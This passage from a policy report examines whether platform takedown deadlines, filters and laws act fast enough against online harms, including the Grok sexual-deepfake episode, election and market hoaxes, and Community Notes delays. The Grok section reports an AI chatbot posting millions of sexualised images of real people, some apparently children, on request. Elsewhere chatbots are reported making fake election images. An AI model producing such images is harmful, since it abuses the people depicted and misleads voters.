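Austria had a law similar to Germany's. The United States gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images. India's limits took effect on 20 February 2026 (Aryan, 2026, *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*). Its limit for official notices was previously 36 hours (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*).

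Under the one-hour and three-hour limits, platforms mostly don't have to decide whether a post is illegal, because an official has already decided. The German law required platforms to judge this themselves, which creates a greater risk that they will make mistakes. Deadlines for official orders, however, give governments more power.

### The risk of removing legal posts

France tried to introduce a 24-hour deadline in 2020 with the Avia law, but its Constitutional Council struck the measure down that June. The Council reasoned that it is often not obvious whether content is illegal, and that the competent authorities should decide. Platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge, so the Council found that the deadline violated freedom of expression.

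Fines add to the pressure to remove legal posts. Suppose a platform expects to pay $1,000 for leaving an illegal post online and to lose $1 by removing a legal one. Its cheapest policy is to remove every post with more than about a 0.1% chance of being illegal. Checking more carefully would spare some legal posts, but a short deadline leaves little time for that. Laws often reserve fines for systematic failures, which weakens the incentive but doesn't reverse it.

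How often this happens is harder to establish. Truong and colleagues reproduce figures from the Future of Free Speech project, which collected Facebook and YouTube comments in three countries over two weeks in summer 2023 and checked how many of the comments that later disappeared were legal.

| Country | Platform | Comments that disappeared | Share of these that were legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
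| Germany | YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France | Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| France | YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Sweden | YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

Of the three countries, only Germany had a 24-hour deadline at the time, and it had the highest share of disappeared comments that were legal. But the share was also high in France and Sweden, and a smaller proportion of Facebook comments disappeared in Germany than in France. Some people had deleted their own comments, and platforms may ban legal speech such as insults or spam. The figures fit the claim that deadlines cause over-removal, but three countries are too few to show that they do.

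India's rules also require platforms to use automated tools to find and block content already restricted under legal orders, according to webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (2026). *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) links this requirement to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms. An official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing challenged the requirement in the Delhi High Court on 25 November, alleging that Meta was restricting posts related to the party's leader Rahul Gandhi.

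The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has asked the same court to restore two Instagram videos reporting on Supreme Court proceedings. Both cases show that fast blocking can affect political speech and journalism, though neither proves that the deadline caused mistakes.

Users can't contest a removal they don't know about. According to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), India's rules don't require anyone to tell users about takedown orders, though an Indian high court held in October that natural justice requires it. Notice and a quick appeal would make fast removal less dangerous because someone could correct a mistake, but a political post restored after a week would still have missed most of its audience.

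### Ways to act sooner

Platforms can block illegal images and videos before anyone complains if someone has already identified them. They compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the file, for each one. Software then compares every upload with a list of these fingerprints and can block a match before anyone sees it, so there is no takedown delay for these copies.

Goldstein and colleagues note that such systems work only for predefined kinds of violation, and that new or ambiguous cases usually need human review. Fingerprints cannot stop the first upload of a file. Strict matching misses cropped or edited copies, while looser matching blocks more innocent files. One wrong entry on the list can block every copy of a legal file. A fingerprint also doesn't show whether a terrorist video appears in propaganda or in a news report, so the method is best suited to material that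 is illegal in any context, such as images of child sexual abuse.

For unfamiliar content, platforms use software that estimates whether a post breaks the rules. Because illegal posts are rare, even an accurate filter can flag more legal posts than illegal ones. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a filter that catches 95% of illegal posts and wrongly flags 1% of legal ones would flag 950 illegal posts and 9,990 legal ones in every million. If the platform removed every flagged post immediately, about 91% of the removals would be mistakes.

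A platform can avoid this by flagging only the clearest cases, but it then misses more. According to figures collected by Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook said that 96% of what its automated systems flagged was a real violation, but that they caught only 52% of violations. For users' content on YouTube, 86% of what was flagged was a real violation, and 0.15% of violations were caught. YouTube claimed to catch 99.96% of violations in advertisements, and the researchers question whether two catch rates so far apart are comparable. If Facebook's 52% applied equally to all harmful posts, even instant removal could contain only those with an *R* below about 2.1.

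Trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose reports EU platforms must handle first, could find some of what software misses, but so far they work on a very small scale. The eight largest social networks reported about 3,500 actions prompted by trusted flaggers in the second half of 2025, compared with about 1.15 million prompted by ordinary notices. Priority treatment also shortens only the time between a report and the platform's response. Truong and colleagues suggest that flaggers concentrate on the most urgent cases, which would help if they found harmful posts within hours of publication.

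The remaining option is to slow the spread of posts to give reviewers more time. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that Facebook could recommend new posts more slowly. According to Edelson's later figures, a typical post gets half of its engagement in three hours, so posts would have to spread eight times more slowly for a removal after 24 hours to prevent the other half. Urgent news and warnings would spread more slowly too.

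Reviewing the posts most likely to go viral, before they do, looks more practical. In Edelson's data, the top 1% of English-language posts, about 400 a day, received 58% of the engagement. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimate that one moderator handles 600 to 800 reports a day. Facebook would need to review many more than 400 posts, because nobody can predict exactly which ones will go viral. A difficult news story also takes longer to judge than spam. But the workload would still be small compared with checking every post.

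A platform could also show a doubtful post to fewer people until someone reviews it. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reduced visibility lowers engagement while leaving a post available. In the paper's simulations, a system that kept adjusting its mix of mild and severe measures used the severe ones more selectively and recovered better from sudden surges of harmful content. A wrongly delayed post can still reach readers later, so the mistake does less harm than a wrongful removal. But the delay has to be short and the platform has to tell the author about it, because otherwise it becomes a removal that nobody can appeal.

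## Sexual deepfakes made faster than they can be removed

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake picture or video, usually made with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual pose. At the end of 2025, the social network X gave its users a tool that could publicly turn almost anyone's photo into a sexualised one. X took 16 days to restrict the tool for everyone.

### The Grok episode

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, which xAI also owns. Users could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture.

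| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the editing feature |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 9 January 2026 (8 January in the US) | X limits image generation through Grok's account to paying users |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users |

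Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives the dates of the editing feature's launch and the two restrictions. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the New York Times, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The earlier period includes the editing feature's first two days, so Musk's promotion probably mattered at least as much as the launch.

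The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion suggests a total of about 3 million sexualised images, or an average of 190 a minute for 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

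CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) points out that CCDH did not say how many of the people had consented. The 3 million therefore includes any pictures that adults requested of themselves.

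Two other analyses used different definitions.

| Source | Images analysed | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | Images with people in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

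The last row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The New York Times count is the most conservative and leaves out men. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is about four times CCDH's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that weren't sexual. All three studies used software to sort the images. Their estimates are close enough to put the number of sexualised images in the millions, but none of them can establish how many showed someone unwilling.

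X was slow to remove even the clearest violations. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children were still public, about a week or more after Grok made them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that people could still open an image through its direct web address after X removed the post.

### What a 48-hour limit would allow

American platforms now have 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a victim asks them to. At CCDH's estimated rate, this is how many more sexualised images Grok would make in that time:

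190 × 60 × 48 = 547,200

The New York Times estimate for women alone gives about 400,000.

If images appear at a steady rate and each stays up for the same length of time, the number online at any moment is the rate multiplied by that time. So if every victim complained immediately and X removed each image at the 48-hour deadline, about 547,000 of these images would be online at once. If victims took five days to find and report each image, there would be about 1.9 million. In that case, cutting X's removal time from 48 hours to two would reduce the number by 27%, while halving Grok's output would reduce it by 50%.

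X could probably have found the staff to handle that many reports. Schneider and Rizoiu cite a workload of 600 to 800 reports a day per moderator, and at that rate 340 to 460 moderators could review 190 images a minute. But someone would first have to report every image, and a moderator looking at a picture of a woman in a bikini usually can't tell whether she consented to it.

### Why removal does little for victims

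Victims of sexual deepfakes usually have to search for the images themselves. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), University of Michigan researcher Li Qiwei says that victims must document each image, report it, check whether it has been removed, and start again when it reappears on another site. Fingerprint filters can miss cropped or edited copies. Many images also circulate in private groups, in disappearing messages that the victim never sees.

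Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through the reporting process on seven large platforms, including X, TikTok and Instagram. Most kept a reported image visible while they considered the report. In some cases the platform hid the image only from the person who had reported it. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and heard that reporting was hostile and rarely worked.

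A deepfake can do its damage without going viral. Many of the targets are classmates, colleagues or former partners of the person who requests the image. If thirty people at a victim's school see it, the victim has already been humiliated, and removing the file that evening doesn't make those people forget it. The models of spread in earlier sections count posts and views, so they understate this harm, which depends on who sees the image.

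### An audit of X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether X acted on reports. The researchers used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women and posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's rule against nudity without consent.

| Type of report | Removed within 21 days | Time to removal | Accounts suspended |
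|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 25 of 25 | 13 to 25 hours | 5 of 5 |
| Nudity without consent | 0 of 25 | Not removed | 0 of 5 |

American law requires platforms to act promptly on valid copyright notices, and at the time no federal law required the same for intimate images. The researchers conclude that X responds to legal pressure. The two forms also differed in other ways. For example, only the one for intimate images required official identification. The test covered only one platform, and its pictures got about eight views each in three weeks. X might treat a widely shared image differently.

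Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a victim can't properly claim a picture that someone else took. X also passes the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the image. The audit exposed a weakness in fast removal too. X took down all 25 images even though the women didn't exist and the researchers had made up their addresses, so a false complaint about a lawful picture might have worked just as well.

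Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms in May 2026 and found some way to report deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. The check covered reporting forms, so it doesn't show how quickly the platforms remove deepfakes.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably doesn't apply to many of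 Grok's bikini pictures.

The legal guide *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that a victim, or someone acting for them, must sign the removal request and give enough information to locate the image. The request must also include contact details and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. The platform's 48-hour deadline starts only once it has all this.

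The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duty, opened a complaints website on the day the duty took effect. It also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, whose software undresses people in photos, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised victims to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours. Authorities have seized website domains under the Act for the first time, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* by NCOSE, a group that campaigned for the law.

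The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, worries that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints. Platforms face a fine if they leave up an unlawful image but are immune from claims if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She fears that people will use the law against sex workers, trans people and political speech. Outsiders may struggle to tell how often this happens, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish figures on these removals.

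Early evidence also suggests that the criminal ban did little to deter people who share deepfakes on specialist forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three such forums in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known deepfake site, shut down after losing a key service provider. The researchers used other pornographic sections of each forum to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events.

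On one site, the deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than expected. A request board on the forum 4chan gained about 3,294 more, and 86% of the opening posts sampled there were requests for a deepfake. The 4chan result is less certain because the researchers had only ten boards to compare. On the first site, posting began to rise weeks before the vote.

Some of this presumably came from MrDeepfakes users moving to other sites, but that alone doesn't seem to explain it. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of 134 a week. The first site's gain was several times larger, even if MrDeepfakes was much busier near the end and its posts aren't quite comparable. The data end in September 2025, eight months before the 48-hour duty began, so they can't show whether compulsory removal works.

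### Suing the company whose model made the image

The Take It Down Act doesn't let victims sue a platform for failing to remove an image, but several people have sued xAI under other laws. One says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photo of her at age 11 and shared them online (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*).

xAI is easy to identify and far richer than most defendants, so the threat of damages ought to affect it. The main obstacle is legal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for content that somebody else provided. That usually covers a platform when a user uploads a deepfake. But Grok generated the pictures itself and posted them from its own account.

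The protection doesn't cover content that a company helped to create, so victims can argue that xAI is responsible for the images because it made them. A company in xAI's position can reply that the user chose the photo, wrote the request and used the software as a tool, like a photo editor. The user's request determines who appears and what they are wearing, but the model generates a body that was never in the photo. American courts have little precedent for deciding which contribution determines responsibility. If they side with victims, the company will have a strong financial reason to prevent such images. If they extend the protection, victims will have to seek damages from users, many of whom are anonymous or have little money.

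In July 2026, xAI was still defending these suits and had also sued a user who had been arrested over images he made with Grok, asking the court to make him cover what xAI might owe his victims. The company said it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The eventual risk of arrest is higher, because investigations take time and several reports can concern one person, but it may still look small to someone typing a request.

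### Banning the tools

Banning the tool is a control before release, unlike removal duties and lawsuits, which begin after the image exists. The EU has prohibited AI nudification apps since 2 December 2026 under changes to its AI Act, which were agreed on 7 May according to Tech Jack Solutions. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

Minnesota has tried to stop these images from being made. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids websites and software developers to let users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

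xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect, claiming that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. In September a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that the matter wasn't urgent, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But on 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

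xAI's objection is that the law covers far more than abuse. It says that pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear could count, and that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. Masnick, who has little sympathy for xAI, makes the more careful version of this argument in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota's highest court upheld an older law against sharing private sexual images in 2020 because it applied only to people who shared them intentionally and without consent, and had seven exemptions. The new law doesn't require either intent or lack of consent. An adult who wanted such a picture of herself could not use the tool to make one.

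Minnesota answers that its legislature must be able to stop tools that produce these images in such numbers. The judge noted that xAI doesn't dispute the state's interest in doing so. xAI also told the appeals court that Grok already has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. If that is true, obeying the law should burden xAI little except in borderline cases.

An exception for consent would make Minnesota's law easier to defend in court but harder to apply. Software can't tell from a photo whether the person in it agreed. A company could require users to prove that they are editing their own face, but it would have to collect identity data from people who want to make sexual images of themselves. A law with no exception avoids this problem but bans some lawful pictures. That drawback seems small compared with the harm from sexual deepfakes, but American courts require a close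 fit between a restriction on speech and the harm it prevents, and Minnesota's law looks vulnerable on that test.

### Whether safeguards reduce the number of images

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly once X limited the feature to paying users. After the second restriction, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis on X, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual images in private. These observations are from the weeks after a scandal, when some users would have lost interest anyway, and nobody has published a controlled comparison.

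The episode shows that xAI could change its product quickly when it had a reason to. The Philippines lifted its ban on Grok within about a week, after xAI agreed to remove the tool's ability to make pornographic content there. In Minnesota, xAI changed Grok after the law took effect but before the judge ruled on it, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). If xAI had put the January limits in place before launch, it would have temporarily lost a popular feature but spared many of the people in those pictures.

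People determined to make a deepfake have other tools. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of the roughly 2,000 examined closely, 96% targeted women. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it privately, where X's filters don't apply and a removal request can't stop it.

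But such tools existed before Grok's editing feature, and their public output never came close to Grok's. MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok made that many sexualised images in under four hours, though a video takes more work than a picture. Most people who asked Grok to undress someone had probably never installed a specialist model, and many wouldn't have bothered to. A refusal from the tool they already use may be enough to stop them.

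## False reports that do their damage before a correction

Some false reports do harm by influencing a decision that people make only once, such as how to vote, whether to sell shares or whether to take their money out of a bank. After that decision, a correction changes little, even if it reaches everyone who heard the report. Removing a sexual deepfake late, by contrast, still does some good, because the deepfake can hurt the person in it for as long as others can see it.

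Unlike voters in an election, investors and bank customers don't share a fixed deadline, but each wants to act before the others do, so a false report can do most of its damage within hours or even minutes.

### The fake recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio recording appeared online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both quickly denied the conversation had happened. But Slovak law bars the media from discussing election news in a "silence period" just before the vote. The rule restrained the news organisations best placed to expose the fake, while other people kept sharing it on Telegram and in chain emails. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who wanted to end military aid to Ukraine.

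The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reported that the deepfake "swung" the election result. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* also gives it a key role in Fico's success, but calls the analysis speculative.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point to other explanations. Pro-Russian websites had been campaigning in Slovakia for more than a decade. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed claims about election manipulation. Many listeners therefore already suspected the manipulation that the recording seemed to prove.

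Šimečka's lead in exit polls doesn't show that the recording affected the election result, although some commentators thought it did. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that Fico's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls are also taken after people vote, so they should already reflect any votes that the recording changed.

The size of Fico's victory also makes a decisive effect unlikely. His party won by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. For the recording to have created that lead by switching voters from Šimečka's party to Fico's, almost 75,000 people would have had to change their vote. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reports in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands of people heard it. More may have heard it through private messages, and it may have discouraged some of Šimečka's supporters from voting. But nobody has measured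 its effect, and a fake that moved a few thousand votes could decide a closer election.

### Whether election deepfakes matter as much as people feared

Sceptics argue that most people get their news from mainstream sources and see little misinformation, so more convincing fakes would make little difference. De Nadal and Jančárik acknowledge that several studies support this, but doubt it holds in countries like Slovakia, where few people trust the news. They add that researchers can't easily see what spreads through encrypted messages, and that prominent Slovak politicians shared the recording.

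Campaigns now use AI far more than they did in 2023. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". But ten days before the vote, the effect of such advertisements was still unknown, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

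Evidence about foreign campaigns also doesn't show whether they changed anyone's vote. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters, but that figure only counts the stories.

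The sceptics are probably right about elections so far, since no one has shown that a deepfake changed a national result. Their evidence is weaker for a fake released in the last two days of a close race, because pollsters would have almost no time to measure a change and researchers could miss a real effect.

### The fake explosion near the Pentagon

The effect of a false report is easier to see in share prices. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake photo of an explosion near the Pentagon spread from Facebook to Twitter. The Russian state outlet RT repeated the claim to more than three million followers, as did an account that had a verification tick and falsely suggested a link to Bloomberg News, according to Dogwood's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*.

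The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and then quickly recovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023). The New Arab's *Fake image Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* describes a dip of 0.29% that lasted a few minutes. The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) reports a 0.15% fall, with the index back above its previous close by 10:11.

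The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to Kertscher at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. If the 10:11 figure is right, prices had recovered before the denial. Traders had presumably learned of the hoax elsewhere, or noticed that nobody could confirm the explosion.

The dip cost most investors nothing, because they didn't trade during it. Someone who sold $1 million of shares at the bottom lost about $3,000 to whoever bought them, and the correction did not reverse that sale. A person who had bet on a fall before posting the photo could have made money. Nobody has established who created the photo, so the threat of damages would have done little to deter its creator.

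### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a harder case because the bank really was weak. It had sold bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion and needed new capital. On 9 March its customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Investors noticed first. Tweets with Silicon Valley Bank's stock ticker, SIVB, jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, about two and a half hours before tweets with its name did, according to *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023).

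*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect of social media by comparing regional banks that had more or less exposure to Twitter before the crisis. During the run, banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value. The June 2023 version of the paper had put the difference at 6.6 points. Among banks that already had other weaknesses, high exposure was also associated with larger deposit outflows that quarter.

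The researchers measured banks' exposure to Twitter discussion before the run, so the run can't have caused it. But customers of much-discussed banks may have differed in other ways, such as knowing one another and sharing news privately. Quarterly deposit figures also can't show how many hours earlier people withdrew their money because of Twitter. The evidence that social media made the run worse is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much faster it made the run.

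The amount of attention on Twitter predicted losses, but negative sentiment did not make the run worse. This fits how bank runs work. Suppose a bank owes its customers $100 million and has assets worth $105 million if it can wait, but only $80 million if it must sell them this week. The bank can pay everyone if they wait, but if they all demand their money now, it runs out after the first $80 million. A customer who knows that the bank is sound should still withdraw if she expects others to panic, so a correction has to convince her that other customers believe it too.

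### How late Community Notes arrive

X relies on its users to correct misleading posts through Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes and rate each other's. A note appears under a post only after raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This requirement makes it harder for one political side to control the system, but it also delays the note.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, studied 237,180 fact-checked posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Fact-checking notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post. By then, much of the spread had already happened: of the reposts that posts with notes received in their first 36 hours, half came within 6.25 hours on average. A note cut reposts after it appeared by 61.2%, but total reposts by only 14.9%. The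 researchers estimated that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 52.3%.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, reached similar results with a different method. They compared 6,757 posts that received notes in spring 2023 with weighted averages of similar posts that did not. Notes reduced the reposts that came after them by 46.1% and total reposts by 11.6%.

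| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes did less to stop people seeing the posts. Total views fell by only 5.5%, and a voter can be misled by a post without sharing it.

Most misleading posts that volunteers try to correct never get a visible note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025) found that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note received one that raters judged helpful. If the 14.9% reduction applied to the posts with helpful notes, and they were as popular as the rest, notes would have prevented about 2% of reposts across all the posts volunteers tried to correct. Notes on political posts are shown less often because raters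 are less likely to agree. The paper cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election.

X has allowed AI systems to write Community Notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86% by September 2026. When the largest AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the AI was first 60% of the time.

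Human volunteers still rate the notes, and AI hasn't made that step much faster. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the median wait from writing to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In the field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), AI notes that X eventually showed took 7.38 hours, compared with 5.90 for human ones. Half of the posts are also more than three hours old when they reach the largest feed that AI writers choose from. Adding six hours for the ratings brings the total to roughly nine hours, and by then more than half of the reposts have already happened.

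X has also tried having an AI system draft notes and revise them using volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1.8% of these joint notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by humans alone. The joint notes attract few raters and take longer to get a verdict.

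A note that took 18 hours to appear would have come too late to help with the Pentagon photo. For SVB, an 18-hour wait starting at 9 a.m. on 9 March would have ended at 3 a.m. the next day, after customers had withdrawn the $42 billion. A note could have appeared before the Slovak vote, but it would not have reached most people who had already heard the recording, or anyone who heard it on Telegram or by email.

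### Remedies that act in time

Trading halts and deposit guarantees can work before anyone knows whether a report is true. American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. The Pentagon dip was less than a twentieth of the size needed to trigger a halt, and prices recovered without one. If a more frightening fake caused a 7% fall, 15 minutes might be long enough for officials to deny it. But a halt also stops people from trading on real news, and traders may rush to sell if they expect one.

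A deposit guarantee removes the reason to join a run, because customers get their money back even if the bank fails. The American guarantee normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and more than 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. The government guaranteed all of them on 12 March, two days after the bank closed. Unlimited insurance in advance could probably have prevented the run, but large depositors would then have less reason to avoid reckless banks. A higher limit for the accounts that businesses use to pay wages would protect some of the customers most likely to panic, while still leaving other large depositors a reason to avoid reckless banks.

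Elections have no equivalent of either remedy. Governments can't easily postpone a vote whenever a suspicious recording appears, because anyone who wanted a delay could then get one by faking a recording. A silence period before the vote can even help the faker, as it did in Slovakia. Lawmakers could at least let news organisations use that period to report that a recording is fake and publish denials. An American ban on deceptive posts shortly before a vote would face the constitutional objections to prior restraint, and a court would have only hours to decide what was deceptive.

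Prepared official channels are useful if officials can check the facts quickly and the public trusts those officials. A fire department can quickly find out whether a building has exploded, but nobody could prove as quickly that Šimečka and Tódová had never had a private conversation. A government that 18% of people trusted was also poorly placed to vouch for them. Canada has made a panel of senior civil servants responsible for warning voters about serious interference, which is less partisan than leaving it to ministers. But even an accurate official warning can influence the vote, so the panel needs a high threshold for issuing one.

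### Whether limits on AI tools would help

True information and ordinary tweets were enough to start the run on SVB without AI. A hoaxer could also have passed off a real photo of another fire as one of the Pentagon. AI made more difference in Slovakia, because imitating two well-known voices convincingly would otherwise have taken skilled impersonators or a lot of editing.

Existing limits are also unreliable. Ahmed reports that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and October 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories but still made fake election images. Most also failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

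Better limits on AI tools would probably do less here than they could against sexual deepfakes. The harm from Grok came from millions of images, many requested by people who would not have looked for another tool. An election hoax may need only one recording, and someone trying to change a government has good reason to find software without limits. Tools that refused to imitate a candidate's voice without permission would still stop some casual hoaxers, but they would also block some satire and do nothing about false stories that people type themselves.

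## Software attacks and the time it takes to patch

Programmers can often repair a software flaw before anyone exploits it, whereas nobody can correct a false report before people hear it. Someone finds the flaw, the software's makers write a patch to fix it, users install the patch, and attackers target the users who haven't. Sometimes attackers find the flaw first and exploit it before a patch exists.

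The *time to fix* runs from the day the makers learn of a flaw to the day they publish a patch. It was 71 days for two flaws that put much of the web at risk in October 2026. The *time to patch* is how long users then take to install the patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The *time to exploit* runs from the patch to the first known attack, and is negative if the attack comes first. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the average at 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and five days in 2023.

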